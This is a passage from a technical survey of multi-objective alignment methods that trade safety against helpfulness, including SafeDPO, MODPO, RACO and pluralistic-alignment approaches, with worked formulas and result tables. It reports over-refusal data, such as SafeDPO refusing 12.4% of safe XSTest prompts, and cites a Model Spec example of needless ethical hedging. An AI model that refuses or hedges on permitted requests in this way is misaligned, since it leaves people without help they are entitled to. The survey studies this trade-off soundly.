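A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset dangerous ones. If three responses each have a cost of −3 and a fourth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.25, which meets a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). A model can therefore still trade safety for helpfulness on some prompts, which ranking safety first was meant to prevent.

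Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. The method in that paper requires the limit to hold with high confidence. A later method constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

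### Floors on the other objectives

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply the same kind of constraint directly to preference pairs, without a reward or cost model. Their method, MOPO, maximises one objective while keeping the others above set floors:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[q_k(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] \ge b_k$$

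Here $y$ comes from the trained policy and $y'$ from the policy that produced the dataset. The functions $p$ and $q_k$ give the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ on the main objective and on each of the others. A floor of 0.6 on harmlessness means that annotators should find the trained policy's response less harmful at least 60% of the time on average.

Agnihotri and colleagues call the objective they maximise "primary" and the others "secondary". If harmlessness only has to reach a minimum level, it is the secondary objective, even though the method has to satisfy it first. Huang and colleagues reverse these terms.

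A toy problem in the paper shows why conflicting pairs matter. A model chooses a number $y$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out terms that don't depend on $y$, one objective is $\sqrt{y} - y$, which is highest at $y = 0.25$, and the other is $-y^2$, which is highest at zero. Between 0 and 0.25, any gain on one is a loss on the other. The compromise depends on the minimum set for the second objective. For example, a minimum of −0.01 limits $y$ to 0.1, where the first objective reaches 0.216, below its maximum of 0.25.

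When the same response in a pair is better on both objectives, the pair gives no information about which of these compromises to choose. When Agnihotri and colleagues trained with DPO on only such pairs, the resulting policies missed large parts of the range of best compromises. SPA gives most of its weight to these pairs, so it may have the same weakness.

MOPO also allows for errors in the data, because with a limited number of comparisons a policy can seem to meet a floor when it doesn't. It estimates a pessimistic value for each $q_k$ by shifting weight, within a set distance of the reference model, towards responses that do badly on that objective, and applies the floor to that value. According to the paper, models with several billion parameters trained with MOPO did better than the baselines on every objective. But the floors apply to averages, so safety compensation remains possible.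 Agnihotri (2025) also warns in his dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, that methods which adjust a penalty during training, as Safe RLHF does, often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate.

### Ruling out every unsafe response

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the constraint that Safe RLHF had relaxed. It treats safety as a yes-or-no label and gives every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then gives unsafe responses zero probability and safe ones the usual probability, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This is a threshold rule, because any safe response beats any unsafe one and helpfulness decides between safe ones.

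SafeDPO puts safety before helpfulness by changing only the training data. If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps their labels. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then runs ordinary DPO on the resulting data. Pairs in which only the more helpful response is unsafe therefore carry full weight in training, with the safe response labeled as preferred.

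The proof also shows how large a finite penalty would have to be. Suppose the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least $\delta$, and the trained policy should give unsafe ones at most $\varepsilon$. A penalty $C$ on unsafe responses is large enough if

$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If helpfulness rewards range over 10 points, $\beta$ is 0.1 and half of the reference model's responses are safe, a penalty of 10.7 on unsafe responses keeps them below one in a thousand. Ten points of that penalty offset the largest possible gain in helpfulness. A moderately large penalty is therefore enough to make unsafe responses rare, although reducing their probability to exactly zero would require an infinite one.

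For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, Kim and colleagues also subtract a target margin to push the two responses further apart. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, which makes sense because a reward of minus infinity already requires an infinite margin. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety training, calls the target margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the objective. Results were similar for target margins from 0 to 20, but a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

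In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, about 97% of SafeDPO's responses were safe according to a cost model, and all of them according to GPT-4. Simply removing the pairs with an unsafe preferred response worked much less well. GPT-4 also rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, but people disagreed. Five annotators judged responses to 100 test questions on both objectives:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
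| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

These annotators judged that both safety methods had reduced the model's helpfulness by over 40%. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how the dataset defines helpfulness, and they suspect that GPT-4 tends to rate safer answers as more helpful. SPA's helpfulness scores also come from judge models, so they could favor safer answers too. However, the students who checked GPT-4o's verdicts for SPA agreed with it on 89% of the helpfulness comparisons for the Llama model on PKU-SafeRLHF.

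A ban on unsafe responses can make a model refuse harmless requests. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly (%) | Unsafe prompts answered safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0 | 14.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0 | 81.5 |
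| DPO without unsafe preferred responses | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF, but Safe RLHF gave harmful answers to 31 of the 200 unsafe ones. Which is better depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal. Putting safety first settles this for a single prompt with a known risk, but leaves open how cautious a model should be when it's unclear whether a request is dangerous.

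### Rankings in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies also rank principles in documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, and the higher level wins when two conflict. Hard rules rank highest. Neither users nor developers can override them, and they are mainly meant to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegal acts. Defaults that users or developers can change rank below them.

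A hard rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted generally overrides the default policy against abuse, so safety doesn't come first at every level. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that require it to refuse or give a safe partial answer. This is closer to SafeDPO's rule than to SPA's, because the limits come first and what the user wants decides most of the rest.

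Even then, the ranking leaves some trade-offs open. For actions with side effects, the Spec lists considerations, such as avoiding irreversible steps, that the model has to balance against finishing the task quickly. OpenAI argues that a short goal like "be helpful and safe" can't replace this guidance, because its meaning depends on context and people's values.

One of the Spec's examples would be difficult for a strict order. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan, and an answer that dwells on the need to justify the business ethically is a violation. A judge model might well give that answer an extra point for harmlessness, and under a strict safety-first order one point would be enough for that answer to win.

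## The case for balancing objectives instead of ranking them

Balancing objectives avoids outcomes like the one in the tobacco example, because a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a tiny loss of safety. Researchers who favour this approach disagree about how to do it, and some argue that much of the conflict comes from the training data, not the objectives.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto frontier

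Take five invented models, each with a score from 1 to 10 on safety and on helpfulness.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Total, equal weights | Total, safety counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 102 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 17 | 98 |
| C | 7 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 78.5 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 15 | 69 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 13 | 85 |

Nobody should choose E, because B is better on both objectives. The other four models make up the Pareto frontier, the set of best available compromises, because no model dominates any of them. A strict order leads to A, which gives up six points of helpfulness to gain one point of safety. B wins if the two objectives are weighted equally. With other weights, A wins only if safety counts more than six times as much as helpfulness, and D wins only if safety counts less than a third as much.

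No choice of weights gives C the highest score. C beats B only if safety counts less than a quarter as much as helpfulness, and it beats D only if safety counts more than half as much. Weighted sums can miss compromises like C, which lie where the frontier curves inward.

A safety threshold of 9 would also pick B, so the example counts against a strict order but not against every rule that puts safety first.

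### The other objective as a target margin

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, train a separate model for each of several weightings of the objectives instead of looking for one correct weighting. People with different priorities can then choose between the models. With reinforcement learning, each weighting needs its own training run, which is unstable and takes a lot of compute. Their method, MODPO, replaces those runs with training on a modified DPO loss.

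Suppose helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$. The DPO derivation links the combined reward to the best policy for it:

$$w\, r_h(x,y) + (1-w)\, r_s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The training pairs record which response people found more helpful, so their labels depend only on $r_h$. Solving for $r_h$ and subtracting the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's removes $Z(x)$, as in DPO. This gives the loss

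$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l}{w} - \frac{1-w}{w}\,\Delta_s\right), \qquad \Delta_s = r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)$$

where a separate reward model, trained once on safety labels, supplies $\Delta_s$. The last term is a target margin. If the more helpful response is also safer, the target is positive and the policy has to separate the two responses further. If it is less safe, the target is negative and the policy can stop sooner. With equal weights and a policy margin of zero, a safety gap of 4 in favour of the helpful response gives the pair a weight of 0.98, while a gap of 4 against it gives a weight of 0.02.

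If the data contain labels favouring each response in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the best margin is the weighted sum of the helpfulness gap and the safety gap. This sum can be negative, and the policy then learns to prefer the safer response. But with only one label for each pair, the loss always pushes towards the more helpful response, even if only weakly. MODPO therefore gives little weight at first to pairs in which the more helpful response is much less safe.

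Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on long answers to factual questions. The baselines included reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, picking the best of several sampled responses, and adding together the DPO losses for each objective. MODPO matched or beat the baselines and used about a third of the computing power of reinforcement learning.

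Another baseline was a DPO version of reward soups. This method trains one model for each objective from the same starting point and then averages their parameters, for example by giving the helpful model's parameters a weight of 70% and the safe model's 30%. Two training runs are enough for every weighting of these two objectives, whereas MODPO needs a new run for each weighting. But averaging the parameters does not necessarily average the models' behavior, so the averaged model may be a worse compromise than one trained directly on the weighted reward.

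Writing the weights into the prompt and training a single model to follow them takes even less compute. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found that the rewards of a leading method's responses overlapped substantially across different sets of weights, so the weights only loosely controlled the compromise between objectives.

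### Gradient conflict

A weighted sum can also fail during training. Each objective has its own loss, which training lowers by stepping against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Two objectives conflict when a step that lowers one loss raises the other. If they favour opposite responses in a single preference pair, their DPO gradients are exactly opposite in direction and no step can improve both. Across a whole batch, the gradients are usually only partly opposed.

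For example, in a model with two parameters, let the helpfulness loss have the gradient $g_1 = (3, 1)$ and the safety loss $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gradient is $g_0 = (2, 1)$. A small step against it lowers the helpfulness loss by 7 units and raises the safety loss by 3. A step against $(0, 1)$ would lower both by 1, but the weighted sum with these weights gives a different direction.

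Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for such steps with a method called RACO. It needs no reward models, because it computes a DPO loss for each objective from that objective's own labels. It then adds a correction to the weighted gradient:

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}, \qquad G_p = p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2$$

The constant $c$ limits the size of the correction. The method chooses the coefficients $p_1$ and $p_2$, which add up to 1, to help whichever objective would do worst. In the example the whole correction comes from the safety gradient, so $G = (2,1) + c\,(-2,1)$.

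| Size of correction $c$ | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | −7 | +3 |
| 0.4 | −5 | +1 |
| 0.7 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | −3 | −1 |

Chen and colleagues used one of the three correction sizes in the table, depending on the model. With the smallest, safety still gets worse in this example, but more slowly.

The steps described so far are an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent. RACO adds a cap that stops either coefficient from exceeding the weight the user gave that objective. If the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.6 and the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the cap changes the coefficients to 0.4 and 0.2, and the first objective's share of the correction rises from 40% to 67%. The cap has no effect in the example above because the correction there uses only one gradient, which the method rescales to the same length with or without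 the cap. In a test on summaries, the uncapped method corrected too far towards the objective the user cared less about, and both objectives did worse than with the cap.

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO can settle only at points where the weighted gradient is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted sum settles at such points too, so the proof does not show that RACO finds better compromises.

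The first experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The two objectives, brevity and human-judged quality, favoured opposite summaries in 60% of the pairs. When the objectives had unequal weights, RACO improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on both. The two baselines, AMoPO and a weighted sum of DPO losses, generally improved the more heavily weighted objective but worsened the other.

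The experiment scored each objective by $\sigma(d)$, averaged over held-out pairs, where $d$ is the log-probability of the summary that the objective favours minus that of the other summary. On a pair where the objectives disagree, one gets $\sigma(d)$ and the other $\sigma(-d)$, which always add up to 1. A model can therefore improve both scores only through the pairs on which the objectives agree. RACO learned more from those pairs, but the objectives still conflicted on the rest.

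The second experiment, on BeaverTails, is relevant to strict ranking because the judge, GPT-5.1, was told to put harmlessness first. It compared RACO's responses with those of the same two baselines for four models and three weightings. RACO won 58.5% of comparisons on average, but fewer than half in 6 of the 24 settings. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, which would give each percentage a standard error of about 5.5 points, so several of the wins and losses could be due to chance.

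All six losses came when harmlessness had at least half of the weight. Chen and colleagues report that at high harmlessness weights, RACO was slightly less harmless and much more helpful, while the most harmless methods had usually given up a lot of helpfulness for their harmlessness. Critics of strict ranking object to this trade, and a judge that puts harmlessness first tends to reward it.

### Letting the other objectives overrule one

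Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that even methods like these are too cautious. A weighted sum stops making progress when one objective's gains cancel another's losses, and a method that only takes steps that help every objective stops when no such step exists. A better compromise may still exist, but the model can reach it only if one objective gets worse for a while.

Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), uses reinforcement learning with one reward model for each objective. For every token the model generates, it estimates an advantage $A_k$, which is how much better or worse than expected the token is for objective $k$. If $A_k$ is negative, the method adds up what the other objectives gain and shrinks the objection accordingly:

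$$S_k = \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{w_j}{\|w_{-k}\|}\,A_j, \qquad m_k = \begin{cases} 2\sigma(-S_k/\tau) & \text{if } A_k < 0 \text{ and } S_k \ge 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_{-k}$ is the list of the other objectives' weights. Training then uses $\sum_k w_k m_k A_k$ in place of the plain weighted sum.

Suppose helpfulness and safety each have a weight of 0.5, and a token has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety. The weighted sum is zero, so the model learns nothing from this token. With $\tau = 1$, PLC multiplies the safety advantage by 0.54, which raises the sum to 0.23 and makes the token more likely. With $\tau = 0.05$, which is within the range that worked best in the paper, the multiplier is almost zero and the sum is about 0.5.

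The multiplier depends on how much the other objectives gain, not on how much the harmed objective loses. If the safety advantage in this example were −10, the weighted sum would be −4.5, but PLC with $\tau = 0.05$ would still give 0.5 and reinforce the token. With only two objectives, the "coalition" that overrides safety is helpfulness alone. Safety can override helpfulness in the same way, but anyone who ranks safety first would reject a filter that lets a small gain in helpfulness hide a large loss of safety.

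The consensus in the method's name is between objectives, each represented by a reward model, and involves no people. Tan and colleagues define a "Pareto consensus equilibrium" as a point where the weighted gradients cancel and where overriding any one objective would barely improve the others.

The second condition is strict enough that an ordinary compromise on the frontier, where one objective can gain only at the other's expense, does not count as a consensus. When two weighted gradients cancel, they are equal and opposite, so each objective could still gain by moving against the other, at a rate equal to the length of its weighted gradient. That rate is close to zero only if both gradients are, which means that neither objective could improve much nearby even on its own. The proof that PLC reaches a consensus assumes that the advantage estimates vary less and less towards the end of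 training, and Tan and colleagues concede that the filter might stay active for a long time.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic HH with equal weights, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the responses.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |
| Rewards written into the prompt (RiC) | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| Steps that improve every objective (GAPO) | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
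| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |

PLC even scored higher for harmlessness than a model trained on harmlessness alone, which got 8.71 (the paper seems to have swapped the labels of its two single-objective models). But PLC scored lower on the harmlessness reward model, with 0.18 against 1.12. Changing $\tau$ also had an erratic effect. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the two rewards totalled 2.38 at $\tau = 1$, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.68 at 0.01, so some of the differences between methods may be training noise.

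### Training only on pairs that agree

If joint gains come from pairs on which the objectives agree, a developer could train only on those pairs. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reward Consistency*. They call a pair consistent if the preferred response has the higher reward on every objective. In HelpSteer2's helpfulness data, 40% of pairs fail this test because the preferred response is no better on harmlessness.

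They first trained a Llama 3 model to be harmless and then to be helpful, using different versions of the UltraFeedback data for the second step. The harmless rate is the share of harmless responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The win rate is how often the trained model's answers to AlpacaEval questions are preferred to those of the model before preference training.

| Data for the second step | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
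|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| All pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Only inconsistent pairs | 43.12 | 74.12 |
| Only consistent pairs | 90.96 | 43.35 |
| New consistent pairs | 84.42 | 71.13 |

Filtering protected the model's safety but lost most of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled eight new responses to each prompt, scored these and the original two on both objectives, and kept the consistent pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. The bottom row shows that the harmless rate was 27.9 points higher and the win rate 1.2 points lower than with training on all the original pairs. The paper's headline improvement of 13.37% is the average of these two changes.

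With eight samples, every prompt had at least one consistent pair, in which the same response was both more helpful and safer. A developer who ranks safety first would therefore never need the ranking to label these pairs. But the most helpful response to a prompt may still not be the safest. When Xu and colleagues dropped the consistency requirement on HelpSteer2, the win rate rose from 62.85% to 69.56% and the harmless rate fell from 84.15% to 70.00%. The trade-off therefore remained, and filtering for consistency had resolved it in favour of safety.

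### Keeping the second update away from the first

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the conflict between objectives in the model's parameters. When a developer trains a model for safety and then for helpfulness, the second round can overwrite what the first one changed. OrthAlign restricts the second update to directions in which the first hardly moved the parameters. If safety training moved them along $(1, 0)$ and helpfulness training would move them by $(-3, 2)$, the method removes the first component and keeps $(0, 2)$.

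OrthAlign applies singular value decomposition to the change that safety training made to each weight matrix. This splits the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly training used them. The method then amplifies the weakest directions to find how many it can free for later use before the model's safety reward shifts by more than a set tolerance.

The theorem for OrthAlign assumes that the gradient of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions. It also limits how far the score can rise, but the concern is that the score will fall, so the limit makes sense only if the score is a loss. The evidence for OrthAlign therefore has to come from its results.

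On HelpSteer2, adding the projection to DPO raised the harmless rate from 71.24% to 93.84% and the helpfulness win rate from 60.24% to 65.71%. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of directions available to the second update from 12 to 26, the harmless rate fell from 93.80% to 81.34%, while the win rate stayed between 63.59% and 65.79% from 14 directions onwards. Much of the safety loss in ordinary training therefore seems unnecessary for helpfulness.

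This supports the view that training creates some of the conflict, but it doesn't count against ranking. OrthAlign protects whatever the model learned first and limits later objectives to the directions that remain, so a developer who puts safety first could train for it first and use OrthAlign to preserve it.

### Prompts that leave no room for both

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the ceiling to the prompts. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt in a safety dataset and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5. Over 30% of the responses scored 1, and taking more samples didn't improve the distribution of scores.

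Training on pairs from these larger samples didn't help either. When a Llama 3 model learned safety and helpfulness together, its harmless rate was above 99%, but its helpfulness win rate stayed between 53% and 54.4%, which is the ceiling the paper's title refers to. Training on helpfulness alone had reached 68.32%.

The MORA method finds prompts on which the model's responses are unhelpful on average and has a language model merge each with a different kind of request. In an invented example, a question about how to break into a neighbour's house might become one that also asks how to secure a front door, which the model can usefully answer. The model being trained then answers several versions of the merged prompt. MORA keeps the version with the largest reward gap between the best response that meets the other objectives and the worst one that doesn't, and trains the model on that pair.

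Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 merged prompts. Training on both objectives together with UltraFeedback then gave a harmless rate of 96.54% and a win rate of 79.13%. The next-highest harmless rate was 95.00%, from a baseline with a win rate of 69.06%. Reward soups had a harmless rate of 60.38% and a win rate of 67.32%.

The three approaches to the data and the training can also be compared on a longer sequence, in which a Llama 3 model learns harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness using HelpSteer2.

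| Method | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Truthfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.92 | 72.91 | 66.50 |
| Reward soups | 56.92 | 61.18 | 58.93 |
| New consistent pairs | 85.57 | 74.03 | 66.34 |
| OrthAlign | 91.34 | 68.83 | 67.69 |
| MORA | 99.86 | 72.54 | 71.01 |

The OrthAlign and MORA papers also list results for MODPO on this model, but the numbers are identical to those Xu and colleagues report for two other methods, so they may be a copying error.

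MORA kept nearly all of DPO's helpfulness and almost doubled its harmless rate. If better data can do this, ranking objectives matters only for the conflicts that remain. But these tests measure harmlessness and helpfulness on different prompts. A model that refuses every request in AdvBench and answers every question in AlpacaEval would do very well on both without making any trade-offs. DPO's low harmless rate shows that later training weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is a different problem from having to choose between a safe answer and a useful one.

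The merged prompts don't remove that choice either. No answer to the invented question about the neighbour's house is both fully helpful and safe, and training the model on an easier version doesn't change that. Someone who asks about thoughts of self-harm may also need an answer that carries some risk. BeaverTails comes closer to testing such cases because it scores the same response on both objectives. The methods that scored highest on harmlessness there still lost much of their helpfulness.

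## The case for keeping disagreement in the model

Methods that balance objectives still produce one compromise, even when the people who labeled the data would each choose a different one. Supporters of pluralistic alignment object that differences between people's preferences are information about the people a model serves, and that training should preserve them.

The case is strongest where people still disagree after researchers have allowed for mistakes. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on classifying online comments as toxic. When a comment counts as toxic, over a third of annotators on average disagree, even after a correction for label noise. Majority labels make the task look nearly solved, with a classifier scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Properly accounting for the labels of people outside the majority lowers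 that score to 0.73.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, make the same complaint that RLHF fits a model to an average preference and treats the variation around it as noise. They compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with people's, before and after alignment training. Nearly every model moved further from the human distribution. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero means identical distributions.

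### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to represent disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all three positions in its answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
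- A steerable model argues from whatever viewpoint it is given, such as the needs of people with limited mobility.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as residents do, so half of its answers favour a broad expansion.

Each form requires a decision about which views to represent. For the Overton form, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice creates false balance. For a steerable model, developers have to decide which viewpoints to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can produce a stereotype. For a distributional model, they have to choose a reference population, and the model repeats that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

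Of the 70 works on pluralism and related topics in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, only 29 specify both a form of pluralism and a measured group of people to represent. Counting a paper once for each combination it tests gives 18 cases of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and 4 of Overton pluralism. Early Overton systems combined several models, one for each community, and used another to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives.

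A model can appear pluralistic without representing people's views accurately. If residents hold three positions on car-free streets and a model lists those three plus two others, it covers every real view but includes two that no resident holds. A model can also match the population as a whole while being wrong about groups within it. Suppose two groups of equal size support a policy at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model reverses them. The overall rate is still 50%, so researchers will find the error only if they check each group separately.

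### A split vote as a soft label

The simplest way to preserve a split vote is to use a soft label, which is 0.75 for the short necklace answer.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (*FGD-Align*, AAAI 2026) argue that labels are uncertain for three reasons. In their example, someone asks how to respond to a friend's conspiracy theory. One response recommends calmly explaining why the theory is wrong, and the other recommends empathy and questions. An annotator may waver between the two, which the paper calls individual ambiguity. Different annotators may choose different responses, which is group inconsistency. The objectives may also conflict, because correcting the friend is more truthful but more likely to start an argument.

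Their method turns each rating into a triangular fuzzy number, with a low, middle and high value for the strength of the preference. "Clearly better" becomes (0.8, 0.9, 1.0), "slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) and a tie becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). Ratings in favour of the other response mirror these.

Suppose three annotators rate the short necklace answer as clearly more helpful, and the fourth says the same of the long one. The middle values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.7. The method instead estimates a consensus that discounts outliers, here 0.9, and sorts the $K$ annotators by how close they are to it. The annotator in position $k$ then gets the weight

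$$w_k = Q\left(\frac{k}{K}\right) - Q\left(\frac{k-1}{K}\right), \qquad Q(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(r-0.5)}}$$

(The printed formula divides by $K$ once more, which would make the weights add up to 0.07 instead of nearly 1.) With four annotators, the weights are 0.07, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.07. The dissenter comes last and gets 7% of the weight, so the helpfulness label is 0.84. This result is surprising for a method meant to preserve minority views, since a plain vote count would have given the dissenter 25%.

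The method then combines the labels for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, giving more weight to qualities that annotators agree about. If all four annotators rate the necklace answers as equally truthful and harmless, those two labels are 0.5. With equal weights, the final label is 0.61. Pan and colleagues use this final label as a soft label in the DPO loss, which is then lowest at a margin just under 0.5.

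That small margin still has a large effect on what the model writes. DPO's margin includes the factor $\beta$, so a margin of $m$ multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $e^{m/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the final label multiplies the odds by about 100, so if the reference model was equally likely to write either necklace answer, the trained model would write the short one about 100 times as often as the long one. The best margin for the plain vote share of 0.75 is log 3, which would multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. The soft label therefore preserves the fourth vote in the reward but hardly at all in the output. Starting from even odds, training on the plain vote share would make the output match the vote only with $\beta = 1$.

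The fuzzy numbers don't change the label. They all have the same width, and the method ends by averaging the low, middle and high values, which gives back the middle one. If two annotators choose the same rating, they have the same effect on the label, even if one was sure and the other wavered. Pan and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.0% with fuzzy numbers and 85.5% with single values, but by their formulas the two versions should be identical. The gap of nine test pairs may come from training noise or from code that differs from the formulas.

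They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 200 MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 200 on which they disagreed.

| Training | Agreed pairs ranked correctly (%) | Closeness to 50% on split pairs | Telling split pairs from agreed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO | 79.5 | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| SimPO | 89.5 | 0.597 | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0 | 0.921 | 0.812 |

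The closeness score is 1 minus the average distance between the model's predicted probability and 0.5, so it is highest when the model predicts an even split for every contested pair. For the necklace pair, a model that correctly predicts a 75% preference scores 0.75, while one that predicts 50% scores 1. FGD-Align barely improves on the untrained model's closeness score.

The last column is better evidence for the method. It gives the chance that a random split pair gets a prediction closer to 50% than a random agreed pair does. FGD-Align's 0.812 suggests that the model learned something about which questions divide people. Its responses to contested prompts were also slightly more varied than the untrained model's, whereas DPO made them less varied. The measures of variety count differences in wording, however, and two differently worded answers can express the same view.

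### Choosing whose votes count

A soft label shows how many people disagree, but not who they are. Gordon and colleagues argue that someone designing a classifier usually needs to know who disagrees and why.

The jury learning method trains a network to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts each viewer's ratings. The designer then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset and predicts their ratings. It repeats this with other juries of the same make-up, then reports a combined verdict. It can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict.

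Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset implied, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The system's average error in predicting an individual juror's rating was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for every juror. These results show that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but they don't show whether the changed verdicts were better.

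### An agent for each group of annotators

"Perspectivist" research treats disagreement between annotators as information. Modelling every annotator requires enough labels from each one. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) groups the annotators and trains a separate model, or agent, for each group.

One study used tweets that six people had each labelled as sexist or not. For each of the 348 annotators of English tweets, the researchers calculated how often the person labelled a tweet sexist, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly the answers were divided. A clustering algorithm found three groups, which labelled about 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets as sexist. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and country did not predict which group a person belonged to.

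The researchers first trained each agent on its own group's labels, along with some examples on which the groups agreed and some with the overall majority's label. They then applied DPO to tweets on which the groups disagreed, so one agent's preferred answer could be another's rejected answer. The table shows how often the agents for the two outer groups said yes, and how often the majority of the three agents matched the majority of annotators.

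| Source of the labels | Low group says yes (%) | High group says yes (%) | Team accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 21.5 | 63.5 | – |
| Agents after the first stage | 21.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| Agents with DPO on their own group's pairs | 1.5 | 95.3 | 86.6 |
| Agents with DPO and shared pairs | 22.8 | 55.0 | 89.3 |

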